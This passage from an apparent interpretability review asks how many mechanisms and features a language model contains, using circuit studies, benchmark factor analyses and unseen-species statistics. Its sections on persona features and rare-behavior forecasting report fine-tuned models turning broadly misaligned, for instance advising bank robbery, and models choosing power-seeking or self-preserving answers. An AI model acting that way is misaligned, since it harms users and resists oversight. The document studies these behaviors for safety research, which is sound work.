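The citation used five features from the simple sums, but it also used two groups of features that represent when the journal began. The model also has to recognize that the situation calls for addition, and the researchers don't yet know how it does so across such different texts. A new behavior can therefore reuse most of an existing mechanism and still need additional parts.

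Comparing pruned graphs can also underestimate how many features prompts share. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the graphs' multilingual groups were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of those 20 appeared in all three graphs after pruning.

### Personas and broad misalignment

A few features can also influence a wide range of harmful behaviors. Researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced this in OpenAI's GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on several kinds of bad advice. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

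The researchers looked for what had changed using an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. They selected the 1,000 latents whose average activity rose most on 44 test prompts. They then steered the original model with each latent by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while the answers remained coherent.

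The strongest of these latents, named "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. Its change in activity also perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones that the researchers examined. They propose that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that narrow training on bad answers strengthened some of them. Each character comes with a set of behaviors, so the effects reach far beyond the training task.

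Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant directions can be extracted before any narrow training. If so, many behaviors can change without the model gaining a new mechanism.

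These features have different effects, however. Steering with the toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. No retrained model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single latent. The figure of ten also depends on how Wang and colleagues filtered the latents, so it doesn't include everything involved. They have not traced how a persona feature leads to a particular answer, and each answer may require many other mechanisms.

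### Backup heads

The best-known example of duplication comes from GPT-2 small, in a task called indirect object identification. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go somewhere and Alice gives something to someone, the model should predict "Bob" as the recipient. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, contributed more after the removal.

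*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reproduces this backup effect and lists eight backup heads for the three main ones. In the original study, only four of the backup heads behaved much like name movers, and the others fell into three other groups, so having eight backup heads doesn't mean that the model has eight spare copies of a mechanism.

Backups explain only part of the recovery. GPT-2 small also has heads that make the right name less likely, and their effect weakened once the name movers were removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes the same pattern in Pythia-410M after ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text were removed. The backup response grew with each removal, while the heads that suppress copying weakened until they had almost no effect. Similar recoveries occur in larger models, including the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. *Every Ablation Is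 a Dose* (2026) cites evidence that part of the recovery comes from layer normalization, which rescales the activations. When one contribution disappears, the rescaling can make the others larger without any second mechanism taking over. Counting every recovery as a duplicate would therefore overestimate the total.

Testing one component at a time has the opposite problem, because a backup may appear unimportant while the main component is working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method that first removes a known set of components, then looks for others whose removal has become more damaging. Without a known set to start from, the search is much larger. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three.

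Large models can also reach an answer by more than one route when nothing has been removed. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning through "Texas". The two pathways for adding 36 and 59, by contrast, each supply part of the answer, so neither can replace the other.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways for a model to look up one item in a list of facts. Suppose a prompt says that Ann likes tea and Tim likes coffee, then asks what Tim likes. A positional mechanism finds the second pair and returns its drink. A lexical mechanism finds the pair that contains "Tim". A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to "coffee". They all give the same answer here, so a list of behaviors would have one entry for all three mechanisms.

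### Two algorithms for clock arithmetic

A small network can also learn different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. The networks placed the numbers around a circle, then used one of two main methods to add them.

In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two numbers' angles, much as a person might move the hand of a clock. In the Pizza algorithm, it finds the midpoint between the two numbers and determines which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the algorithms give each possible answer $c$ the scores

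$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ sets how the numbers are spaced around the circle. Both scores are normally highest for the right answer. But if $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the center, the extra factor in the Pizza score is close to zero, and the network can barely tell the answers apart.

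Networks compensated for this by running several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm on circles with different spacings. The network that Zhong and colleagues examined was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three, so one behavior depended on at least three copies of an algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer fits all the groups well. The paper reports this structure in networks of several types, with one to four layers. A network that contains both a Clock and a Pizza therefore has two mechanisms at one level of description and one at a more abstract level.

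### Different circuits for the same task

Automated searches have found far more apparent duplicates than researchers found by hand. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could identify the indirect object, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With all other connections switched off, each circuit always ranked the right name above the wrong one. Further searches brought the total to 20 circuits.

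Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many mechanisms that coexist in normal operation, unlike backups, which matter mainly after damage. Their test is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because switching off about 96% of the connections shows what the rest can do alone, which may differ from what they do in the intact model. Removing the first circuit left 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, so the second circuit evidently could not take over while the rest of the network was running.

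In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether different circuits perform different computations. The task was to copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They extracted 15 circuits from each of five Pythia models, using sets of tokens that ranged from common to rare. The circuits had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger.

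The differences had almost no effect on what the circuits did. Connections found with one set of tokens also worked for the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small networks that used different components to follow two rules, and their method detected the difference. In the Pythia models, counting circuits would have given 15 mechanisms per model, but the evidence supports one. The tests cannot rule out differences at a finer level, such as between features inside a component.

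Duplicate mechanisms can also make a count too low. Parameter decomposition penalizes components that the model can do without, so it may leave out one of two mechanisms when either is enough. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) confirms this in a toy model built with redundant mechanisms, where the decomposition missed many attention components. In a language model, a decomposition for code using two Python libraries appeared complete, but one for web-page styling code showed early signs of missing some duplicates.

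### Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Statistical studies of test scores seem to point to a far smaller total. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying quantities that explain why some models score higher than others. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied it to 29 models and 27 tasks. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variation in scores. The statistical fit was poor, which they expected with so few models.

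*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. More recent studies also found one dominant dimension. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the figure was 79.4% for a set of frontier models.

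None of this means that a model has one mechanism, or three. With a single factor, the analysis describes the score of model $m$ on test $t$ as

$$s_{mt} = \mu_t + \lambda_t\, g_m + \text{remainder}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score on the test, $g_m$ is the model's general ability, and $\lambda_t$ is how strongly the test depends on that ability. Anything every model does equally well is part of the average, so it cannot appear as a factor. If all the models close quotation marks equally well, the mechanisms for doing so don't affect the result, however many there are.

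Mechanisms that improve together are also indistinguishable. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the first component rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Larger models trained on more text tend to do better at almost everything, which produces one large factor whether the improvement comes from ten mechanisms or ten million. In the quantization model, networks learn skills in order of how often they are used, so the number of skills a network has learned would completely determine what it can do, even if there were a billion skills to learn.

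Smaller factors can reflect how companies train their models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis whose second component was "Claudiness", a pattern of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics common in Anthropic's models. This component probably exists because Anthropic's models have had similar strengths and weaknesses, rather than because a shared mechanism improves coding and harms vision.

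*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compares 14 models on 950 measures and finds that one component explains 80% of the variation. The remaining 20% is spread over many small components and is larger than measurement error alone would produce. But the number of models limits how many components such a study can find. As *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out, $n$ models can differ along at most $n-1$ dimensions, so 14 models can reveal no more than 13 components, even with 950 measures. Finding a million separate factors this way would require more than a million models and at least a million tests.

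## Estimating the behaviors and features not yet seen

A list of behaviors or a dictionary of features contains only what researchers have found so far. Statisticians can estimate how much such a collection is missing, using methods they first developed to count species that a naturalist had not yet caught. These methods rely on the rarest items. If many items turned up only once, there are probably many others that could easily have turned up but didn't.

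*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) used this idea to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew. His known works contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 different ones, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. If someone discovered an equal amount of new Shakespeare, it would contain an estimated 11,460 or so new words, with an expected error of less than 150. Efron and Thisted estimated that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words beyond those in his known works.

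They could not give a maximum. If Shakespeare had known another million words, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a body of work this size, only about one would have appeared, and the word counts would look the same.

Fagen and Goldman applied similar statistics to catalogs of animal behavior in 1977. Biologists listing a species' behaviors have much the same difficulty as auditors listing a model's, because a rare behavior may not occur while they are watching. *Using a behaviour discovery curve to predict optimal observation time* describes 30 hours of observation for each of 31 captive red pandas. The researchers could use the rate at which new behaviors appeared to predict how many more they would see in a longer period, but not to predict the total size of the repertoire.

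### The chance that the next observation is new

The easiest quantity to estimate is the probability that the next observation will be of a new type, which statisticians call the missing mass. Suppose type $i$ has probability $p_i$ and researchers make $n$ independent observations. They miss type $i$ every time with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected missing mass $M$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

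The expected number of types that they see exactly once, $f_1$, is

$$\mathbb{E}[f_1] = \sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Dividing the second sum by $n$ gives almost exactly the first, with an exponent of $n-1$ instead of $n$. This leads to the Good–Turing estimate:

$$M \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

It doesn't require knowing how many types there are or how common each one is.

Suppose auditors read 10,000 transcripts, drawn at random from a model's conversations, and record one behavior for each. They find 400 types of behavior, including 120 that they saw once and 40 that they saw twice. The chance that the next transcript shows a new type is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%. If the model has a million such conversations a day, about 12,000 will show a behavior not on the auditors' list.

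*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee for this estimate that holds whatever the probabilities are. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 10,000 transcripts and 95% confidence, that is 5.1 percentage points, so the auditors could conclude only that the chance is below 6.3%. The actual error is usually much smaller. Random variation in the number of types seen once would typically change the estimate by about 0.1 percentage points.

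The guarantee also assumes that the auditors fixed the number of transcripts in advance. If they instead check the estimate after every batch and stop when it looks low enough, they will tend to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound that remains valid however often developers check it. On records of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound with a simple correction for repeated checking, and even tighter than one without the correction.

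The method works without a fixed list of failure types because a developer can count a failure as new if the fixes made so far would not have prevented it. It needs test tasks that represent real use or differ from it in a known way, so it wouldn't work on scenarios that auditors chose because they look revealing.

Anyone using these estimates also has to decide what counts as a type. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the statistics of unseen species to music, calls a convincing answer to this question a crucial step. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) makes a similar point about the situations a deployed machine-learning system encounters. If the auditors applied broader categories to the same transcripts, so that only 12 types appeared once, the estimated chance of a new type would fall to 0.12%.

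### A minimum for the total

Researchers can also use the rarest types to estimate the smallest plausible total. Let $\lambda_i$ be the number of times they would expect to see type $i$ in a sample of this size. If the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are

$$\mathbb{E}[f_0] = \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f_1] = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f_2] = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}$$

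The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the square of the middle sum is at most the first sum multiplied by twice the third. The number of unseen types, $f_0$, should therefore be at least about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. Adding the $S$ types already seen gives the Chao1 estimate, which for the audit is

$$S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 400 + \frac{120^2}{2 \times 40} = 580$$

By this estimate, the auditors have missed at least 180 types. The minimum is exact if the rare types are all equally rare. In that case, the 180 unseen types share the missing mass of 1.2%, and each occurs about once in 15,000 transcripts. If some are much rarer than that, there must be more than 180 unseen types.

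*Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses Chao1 to help decide whether a catalog of chants is complete enough, partly because Chao1 estimates a minimum, which is unlikely to exaggerate the value of further cataloging. For Shakespeare, Chao1 gives a minimum of about 23,800 unseen words. Efron and Thisted reached a higher minimum because they also used the numbers of words that appear three times, four times and so on.

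Another approach is to divide the number of types seen by the share of the probability they cover. In the audit, that gives 400/0.988, or about 405, well below the Chao1 minimum. This estimate is too low because the calculation is right only if all types are equally common. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) adapts this method to estimate how many different meanings a model's answers to one question could have. Counting the meanings in only a few answers gives too low a number. But the adjusted count is undefined when every answer has a different meaning, so the paper combines it with another estimator.

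### How far a sample can be extrapolated

Between the next observation and the full total lies a more practical question: how many new types would a larger sample contain? If the new sample is $t$ times as large as the old one, the Good–Toulmin estimate is

$$U = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

For Shakespeare and $t=1$, this is 14,376 − 4,343 + 2,292 and so on, which comes to 11,430. When $t$ is greater than 1, the powers of $t$ grow so quickly that random variation in the later terms overwhelms the estimate. Efron and Thisted therefore calculated the lowest and highest numbers of new words that would be reasonably consistent with the counts:

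| New text, compared with the known works | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 times as much | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 times as much | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 times as much | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 times as much | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| Unlimited | 35,554 | No limit |

The range is narrow for an equal amount of text, but for ten times as much, the highest number is 2.5 times the lowest.

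*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) reduces the random variation by averaging over different places to cut off the series. It proves that the resulting estimators work for every distribution as long as $t$ is at most roughly proportional to $\log n$, and that no estimator can extend this range by more than a constant factor.

This limit is severe because it grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. The researchers measure error relative to $nt$, the most new types that the second sample could contain. The squared error of their estimators is at most about $n^{-1/t}$, while always guessing half of the maximum has a squared error of at most 1/4. Ignoring constants, the estimators are guaranteed to improve on this guess up to a $t$ of about 7 with a sample of 10,000, and up to about 17 with a sample of 10 billion. A million times as much data extends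 the range only 2.5 times. Unless we assume something about the distribution, we can't use an audit of 10,000 transcripts to predict how many types will appear in a billion conversations, where $t$ is about 100,000.

The usual assumption is a power-law tail. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, recommends a simple estimate of its exponent, $\alpha = f_1/S$, the share of types that appeared once. After an additional sample $t$ times as large as the first, the total number of types seen should be about

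$$S(1+t)^{\alpha}$$

In the audit, $\alpha$ is 120/400, or 0.3. A power law with this exponent predicts that the auditors would have seen about 1,600 types after a million transcripts and 12,600 after a billion, with no limit to the growth. It also predicts about 42 types seen twice, close to the 40 in the example. The counts of types seen once and twice therefore fit a total of 580 types about as well as they fit an unlimited number.

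Even a model that fits more of the counts well can give the wrong total. Efron and Thisted found that a formula by the statistician Ronald Fisher fitted the Shakespeare counts extremely well. But it implied an infinite vocabulary, so they described it as "a model we know must ultimately fail".

### How many theorems a model can name

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied these statistics to what language models know. Their method, KnowSum, treats a model's answers as a sample of its knowledge. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, and 3,000 times to name 50 human diseases. They checked the theorems against sources such as Wikipedia and the diseases against a medical database, and merged different names for the same thing. They then used a smoothed version of the Good–Toulmin formula to estimate how many more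 valid names would appear if they collected 100 times as many answers.

| Model | Theorems seen | Theorems, estimated total | Diseases seen | Diseases, estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
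| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

These theorem counts include only results with "theorem" in their names. GPT-3.5's answers contained more theorems than GPT-4o's, but its estimated total was lower because more of GPT-4o's theorems appeared rarely. The researchers consider the ranking by estimated total more plausible, since GPT-4o was trained on more text.

Other comparisons are harder to believe. By these estimates, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters has learned more than six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It seems more likely that Claude repeated the same famous ones. A model can learn a theorem but almost never include it in a list of 20. The total therefore estimates how many theorems a particular prompt would eventually elicit. Li, Xin and colleagues found that clearer instructions, requests for longer lists and more random sampling all raised the total.

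The extrapolation is also much longer than the tests support. When the researchers hid part of the data and predicted it from the rest, the estimates were accurate, but they tested values of $t$ only up to 3. The reported totals use $t = 100$. The researchers chose this value because the estimates stopped growing at about $t = 80$, but the formula would cause this whatever the model knew. It uses only the first $k$ frequency counts, and as $t$ grows, the estimate approaches a fixed sum. For $k=8$, that sum is

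$$8f_1 - 28f_2 + 56f_3 - 70f_4 + 56f_5 - 28f_6 + 8f_7 - f_8$$

The leveling-off therefore isn't evidence that the model is running out of theorems. The totals changed little when the researchers varied $k$, which counts in the method's favor.

Theorems and diseases are unusually easy to count because they have names and reference works list them. The researchers acknowledge that naming a theorem is different from understanding it, and that proof techniques would be much harder to count. Behaviors and mechanisms are also hard to count, because there is no database for checking whether two of them are the same.

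### Forecasting rare behaviors

When researchers can already define a behavior, they can try to estimate how often it occurs instead of counting unseen types. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* using a query's "elicitation probability", which is how often the model would show the behavior if it answered that query many times. This probability can be as small as one in a million, so researchers can measure how close a model came to failing even in a test with no failures.

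The researchers convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of $e^{-20}$ (about two in a billion), and the riskiest in 1,000 has $e^{-10}$ (about five in 100,000). The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The line therefore predicts $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%, for the riskiest of 100,000.

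To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because they could calculate it without sampling. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

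In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They forecast when the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

Each forecast relies on ten scores, so it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers, although attackers adapt. The largest deployments they simulated had about a thousand times as many queries as the tests, and real deployments can be far larger.

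Later work has mostly tried to measure rare probabilities more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates unsafe versions of a model, samples harmful answers from them, and reweights the results to estimate how often the original model would give such answers. This takes far fewer samples than sampling the original model until it fails. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probabilities of individual rare events by sampling in the model's activation space. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies Jones and colleagues' forecasting method outside language models and fine-tunes agents so that their most serious risks follow the forecast line more closely.

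The assumption about queries remains a weakness. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models, two of them frontier models, would consume extreme amounts of resources. The probabilities varied substantially with the model and the distribution of prompts. All these methods also start with a behavior that somebody has thought of, so they can't reveal how many others exist.

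### Capture–recapture with two dictionaries

Ecologists can estimate a population from the overlap between two samples. They catch and mark $n_1$ animals, release them, and later catch $n_2$. If $m$ of the second group have marks and every animal is equally easy to catch, the marked share of the second sample should match the marked share of the whole population:

$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

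The two Llama dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained with different seeds look like two such samples of a model's features. They had 131,072 latents each and shared 30% of them, or about 39,322. The formula then gives

$$N \approx \frac{131{,}072^2}{39{,}322} \approx 437{,}000$$

Their Pythia dictionaries show that such an estimate can be much too low. The 42% overlap between two of them implies a total of about 78,000 latents, but all nine together contained at least 125,000 different ones.

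One reason is that some features are much easier to find than others. Let $c_i$ be the probability that a training run finds feature $i$. On average, a dictionary contains $\sum c_i$ features and two dictionaries share $\sum c_i^2$ of them, so the formula estimates

$$\frac{\left(\sum c_i\right)^2}{\sum c_i^2} \le N$$

The two sides are equal only if every feature is equally easy to find, which was not the case for the GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained. Their latents recurred in 75% of runs on average. If every latent had been equally likely to recur, nearly all of them would have appeared in 60% to 90% of the runs, but most appeared in nearly every run or almost none.

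If some features are more likely to be found than others, the estimate can be too low by any amount. Suppose the Llama layer has 39,322 common features that every run finds and a billion rare ones, of which each run finds about 92,000 at random. Two runs would share only about eight of the rare features, so the overlap would still be 30% and the formula would still give 437,000. Training both SAEs on the same text adds to the problem, because neither can find a feature that the text never activates.

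The overlap also depends on how researchers match latents. A looser rule that matched 60% of the latents would halve the estimate to 218,000, and a stricter one that matched 15% would double it to 874,000. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share fell as they raised the similarity threshold, for every type of SAE they tested. The overlap also varies with the type of SAE. If two dictionaries of an older type shared 90% of their latents, the estimated total would be only 11% larger than one dictionary.

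Finally, an unmatched latent may not be a feature. Paulo and Belrose measured how the share of latents found in only one dictionary fell as they added more dictionaries. A curve that leveled off above zero fitted significantly better than one that fell to zero. Taken literally, this means that every new training run would add new latents forever, probably because some latents depend on accidents of training, such as which of many equally good ways a dictionary divides up a region of the activation space.

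Automated descriptions don't reliably identify latents that aren't features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions of the latents could score well even though few latents recurred across seeds. If none of the unmatched latents in the Llama dictionaries were features, the two dictionaries would contain only the 39,322 features they share. The 30% overlap is therefore compatible with both about 39,000 features and more than a billion.

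## Whether the number of mechanisms is well defined

The totals in the earlier sections differ by factors of thousands. Some of that difference comes from ignorance, which better tools could reduce. But a count also needs a rule for what counts as one mechanism. Even though a county's terrain is fixed, the number of hills in it depends on how deep the dip between two summits must be for them to count separately. The number of mechanisms in a model may similarly depend on the rule for separating one from another.

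### The case against a complete catalog

Lewis Smith, who co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, has argued that a complete catalog of a model's features may not exist. Smith thinks there is good evidence that models represent many things as directions in their activations, but distinguishes this from the stronger claim that they represent everything this way. If the stronger claim were true, a long enough list of directions, each with a meaning people can understand, would describe the whole computation. A plan to make a model safe by checking every feature needs the stronger claim.

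Part of Smith's case is that nothing fixes the length of the list. A wide enough dictionary can give every data point its own entry. Smith compares this to Funes, a Borges character who remembers everything and gives each number its own name, which defeats the purpose of a number system. The length is also unsettled for shorter lists. Three colors and three shapes could take six entries, one for each color and each shape, or nine, one for each combination. "Dog" could be one concept or a compound of all the breeds, and "greyhound" could be a separate concept or a variation on "dog".

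Another difficulty is that some parts of a computation may have no meaning outside it. For example, a computer program often counts how many times it has repeated a step. The counter is essential, but it doesn't represent anything in the input or output, and only someone who understands the program can say what it does. A model may have variables like this. Even when a latent has an obvious meaning, its role can depend on the circuit. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, although the passages that most strongly activated them suggested something narrower.

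A fundamental objection to counting mechanisms comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A spreadsheet cell represents its value explicitly. Knowledge is tacit when a system reliably behaves as though it knows something, but no part of it represents that knowledge. Suppose a chess player looks up a mental rule for how knights move. If applying each rule required another rule, the chain would never end, so at some point the system must act correctly without consulting a rule. A model could therefore move knights correctly using many small circuits, none of which represents the rule.

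If so, the argument for billions of features is weaker, because Olah's estimate assumed that Claude has a feature for each thing it knows. This also matters for safety, because a model could pursue a goal for which there is no feature to find. Many animals similarly act roughly as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, without representing that goal anywhere.

These objections weaken the case for counting features more than the case for counting mechanisms. Tacit knowledge still depends on weights, so a method that decomposes the weights could in principle find the parts responsible. Smith suggests that circuits may be more basic than features, which may sometimes be just a by-product. Smith's starkest example of tacit knowledge is unusual. When the chess program AlphaZero prefers a move after searching through many possible continuations, the reasons for that preference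 may not appear anywhere in its network. But people wrote the search procedure, which runs outside the network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of that kind inside a language model's weights.

The length of a finite dictionary need not be arbitrary, even though an infinitely wide one would be useless. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem describes conditions under which only one list fits. Experiments can also help decide between six entries and nine. If changing one direction turns blue into red for every shape, the model has a reusable representation of color, because no single change would work for all the shapes if it had learned nine unrelated responses.

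Smith's argument therefore leaves open whether a correct list exists, but it does show that no list of features, however long, can establish that a model lacks an ability. Finding a feature is still good evidence that the model represents something.

### One small network, 45,000 interpretations

Perhaps computations are easier to count than features. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether only one explanation of a behavior meets the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. It uses networks small enough to check every possibility. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

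They define an explanation as an algorithm and its location. The algorithm is a combination of logic gates such as AND and OR, and the location is the neurons that carry out each step. Researchers can search for either part first.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and listed the logic gates that each neuron's activations could represent. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

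One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if only values above 1.5 do. Both interpretations fit its activations, but each leads to a different account of what the next layer does.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

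As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons. The researchers also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

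Some of this ambiguity probably comes from the setup. A circuit that works alone may not be one that the intact network relies on, as with Chen and colleagues' circuits in GPT-2. That objection doesn't apply to the 159 matches, because those tests changed activations inside the network. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, even with a small amount of added noise. A mechanism in a language model has to work on a vast range of texts. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations for each function. This suggests that heavier demands reduce the ambiguity, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions.

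Explanations that differ in detail may also agree at a more abstract level, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found with circuits in Pythia. The adding neuron is better described as adding its inputs than as computing AND or OR, and this description removes the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues anticipated part of this reply by calling two explanations incompatible only if both had the same goal and simplified the network in the same way, so the competing explanations they found aren't just the same account at different levels of detail. They accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but think anyone who expects this should show why.

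The 45,000 figure counts competing explanations of the small network's one behavior, not mechanisms inside it. These explanations can differ in how many gates they use, so the usual tests don't determine how many parts the computation has.

### What philosophers count as one mechanism

In a similar debate about biology, the philosophers of science Carl Craver and Stuart Glennan both hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon. The heart, for example, pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Explaining the pumping requires describing the muscle's contractions and the path of the blood, while explaining the noise mostly requires describing the closing valves. Asking how many mechanisms the heart contains makes little sense until someone says which of its activities need explaining.

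In a language model, what counts as part of a mechanism also depends on what is being explained. To explain why Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers need to include the step from Dallas to Texas. To explain how it names the capital of any state, they can leave out Dallas but have to include the other states. Counting the mechanisms in the whole model would require a list of all the phenomena to explain, and researchers can make such a list as long or as short as they choose.

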